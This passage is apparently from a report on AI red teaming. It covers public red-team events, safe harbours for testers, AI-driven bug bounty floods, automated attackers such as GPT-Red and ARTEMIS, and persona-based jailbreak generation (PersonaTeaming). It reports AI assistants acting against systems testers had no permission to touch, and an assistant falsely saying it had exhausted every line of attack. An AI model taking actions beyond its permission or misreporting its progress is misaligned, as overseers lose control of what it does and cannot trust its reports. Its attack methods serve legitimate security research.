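The winning participant first tried to get the model to agree with common legal misconceptions, but checking each answer took close reading. So they asked about laws that didn't exist, because any summary the model gave would be false and people without legal training could see that. After a judge asked for more examples, the participant submitted 20 prompts, and the developers added a warning about professional advice to the model's description. A clever non-specialist can therefore sometimes design a test that doesn't require an expert. The winner still concluded that safety evaluations will need subject experts, because lawyers are better placed to see where legal advice goes wrong.

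*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint report by the institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, criticises such events on the basis of interviews with 26 people and observation of three public exercises. Its researchers found that organisers invite the public to test systems that companies have already built, but not to help shape systems still in development. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". They want testing to start from people's everyday experiences of harm and to happen early enough to change the design.

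The shoe shop's customers might have said that they didn't want a chatbot handling refunds at all, but bounties don't pay for that answer. But the argument is mainly about who should have a say, and a company could accept it without expecting public participation to produce more valid findings. The researchers also value these events as education, which a count of flaws wouldn't measure.

### Permission to attack

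People who test an AI system without permission can lose their accounts or face legal action. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some companies blocked safety research in their terms of service or suspended people who reported flaws.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish testers who act in good faith. HackerOne already had one for ordinary software and launched one for AI on January 20, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts the AI version promises to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, waive some of its terms of service, and support a researcher if someone else makes a claim over authorised work.

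The promise has limits. Under HackerOne's wording, testers may be acting in bad faith if they withhold a finding until the company pays, cause needless damage, or copy the system to build a competitor. The promise also covers only the adopting company's own systems. If the shoe shop's chatbot runs on another firm's model, the shop can't authorise attacks on that model, and the other firm can still object. Many companies build on models they don't own, so testers could easily attack a model the promise doesn't cover without knowing it.

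Stanford HAI argues that safe harbours increase the scale, diversity and independence of testing. That seems likely, since a nurse or a student has more to fear from a legal threat than a security firm with its own lawyers. Researchers could test this by comparing who submits reports to a company before and after it adopts a safe harbour.

### What the flood of AI-found bugs has changed

Since the start of 2026, platforms have instead had too many reports about ordinary software. Rice (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, reports that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March, 76% more than a year earlier. About a quarter were valid, as before, so HackerOne received nearly 12,000 valid reports and about 35,000 invalid ones. That was some 15,000 more invalid reports than in the same month a year earlier. Companies were fixing only about 19% more flaws.

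AI explains much of the increase. Wordfence, which pays researchers who find flaws in WordPress software, began asking them in late 2025 whether they had used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the share who said yes rose from 16% to about 66% within months.

At first many of these reports were rubbish. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl stopped paying bounties in January because of what its creator, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. But Stenberg later wrote that from around March the slop gave way to "high quality chaos". Better filtering can remove the bad reports, but it won't help with the real ones if nobody has time to fix the bugs.

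Some programmes stopped paying or paid less. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty* ("AI has destroyed bug bounties") that a critical flaw earned $2,257 instead of $9,250 when payments resumed. Intel replaced its paid programme with an unpaid one in September. Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google has suspended its open-source bounty and promised an update in early 2027. Garland blames AI for Intel's decision too, but Antipov notes that Intel gave no reason.

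Bounties as a whole have not collapsed. HackerOne paid $89.1 million in the year to June 2026, up from $81 million. Google cut some rewards for its Chrome browser but expected to pay more in total than its record $17.1 million of 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The money is moving towards proven researchers and harder flaws. In July, GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, created a permanent tier for invited researchers and lowered its public rates:

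| Severity of flaw | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

One critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings earn an invitation. People without a sufficient record on HackerOne can submit up to four reports to build one. GitHub considers this enough for a newcomer with a genuine finding. But if newcomers' reports were valid only at the platform's average rate, nearly a third of newcomers would use all four submissions without a valid report. *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* reports that other companies have responded with stricter background checks.

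These programmes cover software flaws, and few of the changes apply directly to AI red teams. The changes still affect who is available to test AI, because platforms pick AI testers partly by their record on ordinary bugs. A linguist who might once have built a reputation through a few small findings now earns less for them and has fewer chances to submit. Lower pay also appears to drive people away. In 68 cases in HackerOne's own data where a programme cut bounties by at least 20%, valid reports fell by an average of 22% over the next 12 weeks, and critical ones by half. HackerOne profits from high bounties and gives no figures for similar programmes that kept pay the same, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

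The surge has also changed the work clients need people to do. Security leaders told HackerOne in 2026 that confirming a critical finding takes an average of 30 hours. Someone must also remove duplicates, write the fix and tell affected users. Google is steering bug hunters towards complex flaws that still require human expertise, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

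HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, makes a more general argument for keeping people. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026), she points out that if everyone hunts with the same AI models, everyone has the same blind spots. This follows from the mathematics of shared misses, but it also weakens the case for HackerOne's own crowd. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, she says that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers use such models. Two hackers in Lagos and Lima who put the same question to the same model may find the same bug and miss the same ones. HackerOne could test the extent of this overlap by asking researchers which model they used and checking whether those who used the same model file more duplicates of each other's reports.

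## What automated attackers and simulated backgrounds leave for human testers

If nearly every researcher on a platform already works with an AI model, a client may wonder why it should pay for a varied group of people. Software can make thousands of attempts overnight, which is a good reason to hire fewer people for some kinds of testing. A language model will also write as a nurse, a teenager or a Thai speaker when told to, but that is a much weaker reason to hire fewer people.

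### Many attempts at a known goal

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attacks by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. Over 400 days ending in March 2025, users tried to solve 30 capture-the-flag challenges built on language models. They could type prompts into a chat window or write a program to send them. The researchers checked whether each user eventually solved each challenge.

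| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

The published figure for automation, 69.5%, combines the last two rows, so more than half the "automated" cases included work by hand.

Much of the advantage of automated attacks may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 8% in eight attempts and 99% in 472. One program succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped.

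The users also chose their own method, and those who wrote programs were probably more skilled or more determined than the manual group, which includes everyone who typed a few prompts and left. The labels depended partly on persistence, because the researchers began by treating sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual. But people had more reason to automate the hard challenges, which would have lowered the programs' success rate.

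The advantage of automated attackers, whatever its size, applies to goals that somebody has already set. A program can try a thousand routes to a secret string because it can check whether it has found the string. The voice model's imitation of its user, which Ahmad and colleagues count as the discovery of a novel risk, was a different kind of failure. A program trying to extract a password from that model would have logged the conversation as a failed attempt and missed the imitation.

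### Stronger attackers in 2026

Earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) still described people as often the most effective attackers.

That is out of date for set goals. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models while they were trained to resist it. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their own tasks. OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios from the agent competition where Dziemian and colleagues had studied human attackers. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people did so in 13%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include how many attempts or hours either side had, so persistence may explain some of this gap too, though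 the gap is very large.

An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new class of attack, so people are no longer the only ones who can invent attacks. But people had specified what the attacker controlled and what counted as success. When GPT-Red attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, it achieved all three objectives it had been given, including cancelling another customer's order. The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), says in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model missed. OpenAI plans to continue human testing.

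A large set of attacks can also contain little variety. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that the extra attacks may just repeat the same one.

### Agents against professional penetration testers

The most realistic comparison of AI agents with professionals used an ordinary computer network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten specialists $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours attacking a university's network of about 8,000 machines. Several AI agents attacked it too. The best agent, a version of the researchers' own system ARTEMIS, came second on a score that rewarded serious and technically difficult findings. It reported nine valid findings and two false ones.

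That agent outscored nine of the ten professionals, but it could not have replaced all ten. They worked separately, which makes them a nominal group, and between them they filed 69 valid reports covering 49 distinct flaws. The most any one person found was 13. Apart from two flaws that most of them found, the majority were reported by only one or two people.

People and agents also missed different things, which is when pairing a person with an agent helps most. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control page that they operated with a mouse. ARTEMIS handled such pages badly and reported only minor faults in the same machine. No professional found the flaw in an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to open. Both versions of ARTEMIS found it because they didn't need a browser.

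The study's summary compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Both used models from 2025, so their rankings and prices don't show what a company could buy now.

Newer contests have given mixed results. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams with AI were faster in Hack The Box's tests, but the top human team solved more challenges.

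### What an assistant does to a group's variety

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how working with an AI model changes what a group finds. They matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and gave an AI assistant to one randomly chosen person in each pair. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company-style network.

| | With the assistant | Without it |
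|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | about 306 | about 112 |
| Distinct findings | 104 | 62 |
| Findings the other group missed | 58 | 16 |
| People who made findings inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested systems they had no permission to test | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The assistant clearly helped. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with it made more findings, although someone without it had the highest individual score.

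But the assisted group filed 2.7 times as many reports and made only 1.7 times as many distinct findings. The coverage formula predicts some of this gap for any productive group, since the easy flaws run out. The routes testers took are better evidence that the assistant made the testers more alike. Of the 13 assisted testers who made findings in the internal network, 12 first got in through the same application. Two unassisted testers got in through the network's gateway instead. Only one assisted tester had the AI try the gateway, and that attempt failed.

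Eleven of the 16 findings that only the unassisted group made were of high or critical severity. But that group added 20 people, and another 20 assisted testers would probably have made some of those findings too, so the result alone doesn't show that a company should keep some testers away from AI. Yu and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing the combined findings of ten assisted and ten unassisted testers with those of all 20 assisted testers. All the assisted testers also used the same model. Giving them different models might restore some of the variety while keeping the help.

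### Knowing where to look and when to stop

Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI on its own. It made 22 valid findings, more than the average person in either group, including eight that nobody else reported. But it never got into the internal network. It kept working on an application that had already yielded many flaws. One participant, whose assistant had stalled on that application, directed it to a different application, and the assistant got in.

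In another case, the assistant told a tester that it had exhausted every line of attack. When the tester told it to keep looking, it found a way in. A second tester accepted a similar claim and stopped. People intervened 1,131 times, nearly half of them to tell the AI what to do next and about a fifth to restrict or stop it.

Lin and colleagues found something similar when they gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. With the hints, ARTEMIS found each flaw in at least one trial, which suggests that it had the technical ability but had not identified where to use it.

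Hints also helped in the university hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, where the best agent would have come second. Its developers had it retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with occasional guidance, and it solved two more, enough for first place. On one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen, until a person told it to read the code instead. The guidance may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent also got a second try at challenges it had failed, and nobody tested a second try without hints.

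All these targets were conventional systems. An experienced tester's sense of a promising lead may be less reliable with an unpredictable chatbot.

### How to simulate an attacker

Software could perhaps supply the missing variety itself. PersonaTeaming gives an automated attacker a persona, a short description of a person for the model to imitate. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) set out the method. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, tested it on six models and built an interactive version for human testers. It works in five steps:

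1. The program takes a starting prompt from a public collection of harmful requests.
2. It chooses a persona. The researchers wrote four by hand: a political strategist, a historical revisionist, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. The first two are "experts", described by their profession, skills and motives. The others are ordinary users, described by such things as age, ethnicity, religion, politics and wealth.
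3. Alternatively, a language model writes a new persona to suit the prompt. A second request to a model scores the old and new personas from 0 to 1 for how well they fit, and the program keeps the better one. The new one wins ties.
4. The model rewrites the starting prompt as that person might put it.
5. The program sends the result to the target, and a judge model decides whether the answer is unsafe.

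Deng and colleagues compared this with RainbowPlus, an existing program that rewrites prompts by type of risk and style of attack. They added personas to RainbowPlus and measured the attack success rate and the variety of the prompts. The variety score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
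| Political strategist | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts written by the model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users written by the model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks more successful, and those written by a model also made the wording more varied. Personas of ordinary users mostly changed the wording. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's motives help an attack succeed, while details of everyday life make prompts more varied.

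The personas' gains are real, but imitating a person may explain little of them. The historical revisionist persona worked by setting requests in an earlier period, and the words typical of RainbowPlus's own successful prompts show that it was already doing this. None of the test conditions added an equally detailed instruction without a person in it, so any detailed context might have worked as well.

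The variety score also doesn't measure how many different flaws the attacks exposed. A mother and a yoga instructor may use different words to get the same forbidden answer. Every persona started from the same collection of requests, so the personas added no new harms to the list. If the shoe shop's starting prompts were all about refunds, a simulated 74-year-old would ask about refunds too, and the chatbot might never be asked what a website is.

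### Eleven practitioners write their own personas

In the interactive version, testers write a persona, see what the program generates from it and edit the results. Deng and colleagues observed 11 professionals who evaluate or red-team AI. The participants worked by hand for about ten minutes, used RainbowPlus-style categories for another ten, and then used personas for half an hour.

Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, including hobbies and where they came from. When they invented somebody else, they focused on skills. One made up a spy who had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. Some held back when writing as themselves and were more willing to push towards harmful content through an invented character. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back."

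All the participants were surprised by prompts that the program made from their own descriptions. The program turned a product designer's persona into someone who was frustrated by the time spent on accessibility and wanted a speech undermining the needs of disabled people. The target model wrote the speech. Several participants used the suggestions as starting points for their own thinking and used ideas that the program hadn't proposed.

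People who edited the generated prompts more had more successes, with a correlation of 0.79, while those who wrote more personas had fewer. A sample of 11 people is a weak basis for advice, and the count of successes looks doubtful, because Deng and colleagues record none for the participant who wrote the most personas but elsewhere describe that participant getting a harmful answer from the model. The study also can't show that personas beat the other two methods, because participants used personas last, after they had practised, and had the most time for them.

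One participant said most of the generated prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group, not like its members. Deng and colleagues agree that the personas can be stereotypical and should not replace human testers.

### Knowledge or caricature

Survey research shows more exactly what is wrong with simulated people, because researchers can compare a model's answers with those of the group it is imitating. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) made this comparison using two large social surveys and described the simulated population as a "caricature". In one survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real respondents, compared with 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% among real respondents and reached 67% among simulated ones.

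*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews other research which found that models make members of some groups, particularly marginalised ones, too similar to each other. The two results are consistent, because if group membership determines nearly everything about a simulated person, groups will look very different and their members will look alike. Ten simulated conservatives would then give a red team little more than one would.

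Real people also combine traits in unexpected ways that are hard for models to imitate. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes work in which models' output went wrong when a persona combined traits that rarely occur together. It also cites evidence that small changes in how a prompt introduces a persona can considerably change the portrayal. A company might therefore mistake an effect of its prompt's wording for a fact about its customers.

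Such errors can be hard to spot. According to research cited in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025), generated personas can seem informative and consistent while relying on stereotypes and lacking the nuance of personas that people write.

These studies compare opinions and portrayals, not attacks, so a simulated persona that caricatures a group could still be useful for attacking. Someone testing whether a chatbot will produce a stereotype needs to know the stereotype, and STAR found no clear advantage for real group members as attackers. Simulated judges are riskier, because a model that exaggerates how much identity determines opinion will probably also exaggerate how differently groups judge an answer.

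Giving a model a professional persona, such as a nurse, doesn't add to what it knows. The persona may lead the model to use knowledge it wouldn't otherwise have used, but Deng and colleagues cite a study in which simple role descriptions did not improve performance and sometimes harmed it. If the same model plays both the nurse and the patient-facing chatbot, it may also miss, as the nurse, a question that the chatbot failed to ask.

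To test this, researchers could collect questions from real nurses, laypeople, a model told to act as a nurse, and the same model with no role, then count the distinct faults each source found that the others missed.

### Who does what

People and software already divide the work. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human testers tend to concern a particular field, while those for AI agents tend to target harm in general. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that runs the tests while a human operator concentrates on strategy. OpenAI has turned outside experts' findings into tests that software can repeat on later models.

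At the shoe shop, a consumer lawyer might list the legal mistakes that would matter and write 20 realistic questions about faulty shoes. Software could turn these into 10,000 conversations, and a judge model could sort the answers. The lawyer would then read the answers the model flagged as doubtful.

The lawyer should also read some of the answers that the judge model passed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) identifies unreliable automated judging as a major problem and recommends periodic checks by people. If 2% of the passed answers are wrong, a random sample of 200 would contain four wrong ones on average, with a less than 2% chance of containing none. If nobody reads the passed answers, the shop could run 10,000 tests and still have the same mistake in its chatbot.

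More output also means more checking. Reviewers working with Yu and colleagues rejected about 105 of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings and 27 of the other group's 139. Some reports overstated what the tester had demonstrated, and one identified the wrong machine. Somebody also has to keep the software within its permission. The assisted group took 505 actions against off-limits systems, most of them by four people's assistants, while the unassisted group took eight. Yu and colleagues recommend blocking such actions technically, since having a person present wasn't enough.

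Companies therefore have less need to recruit people who mainly try variations on known attacks, because software does that faster and more persistently. A few strong security testers are still worth recruiting to choose targets, notice when an agent is stuck, and question its reports that nothing is left to find. These testers should probably not all use the same model.

Automation has done less to weaken the case for domain experts, speakers of other languages and members of affected groups, because that case never depended on how many prompts they could write. They can think of failures that nobody else had considered, and recognise an answer that only looks right. A company could select for these abilities by showing candidates ordinary conversations that an automated judge had passed, including some with known faults, and hiring the people who notice faults that other candidates miss.
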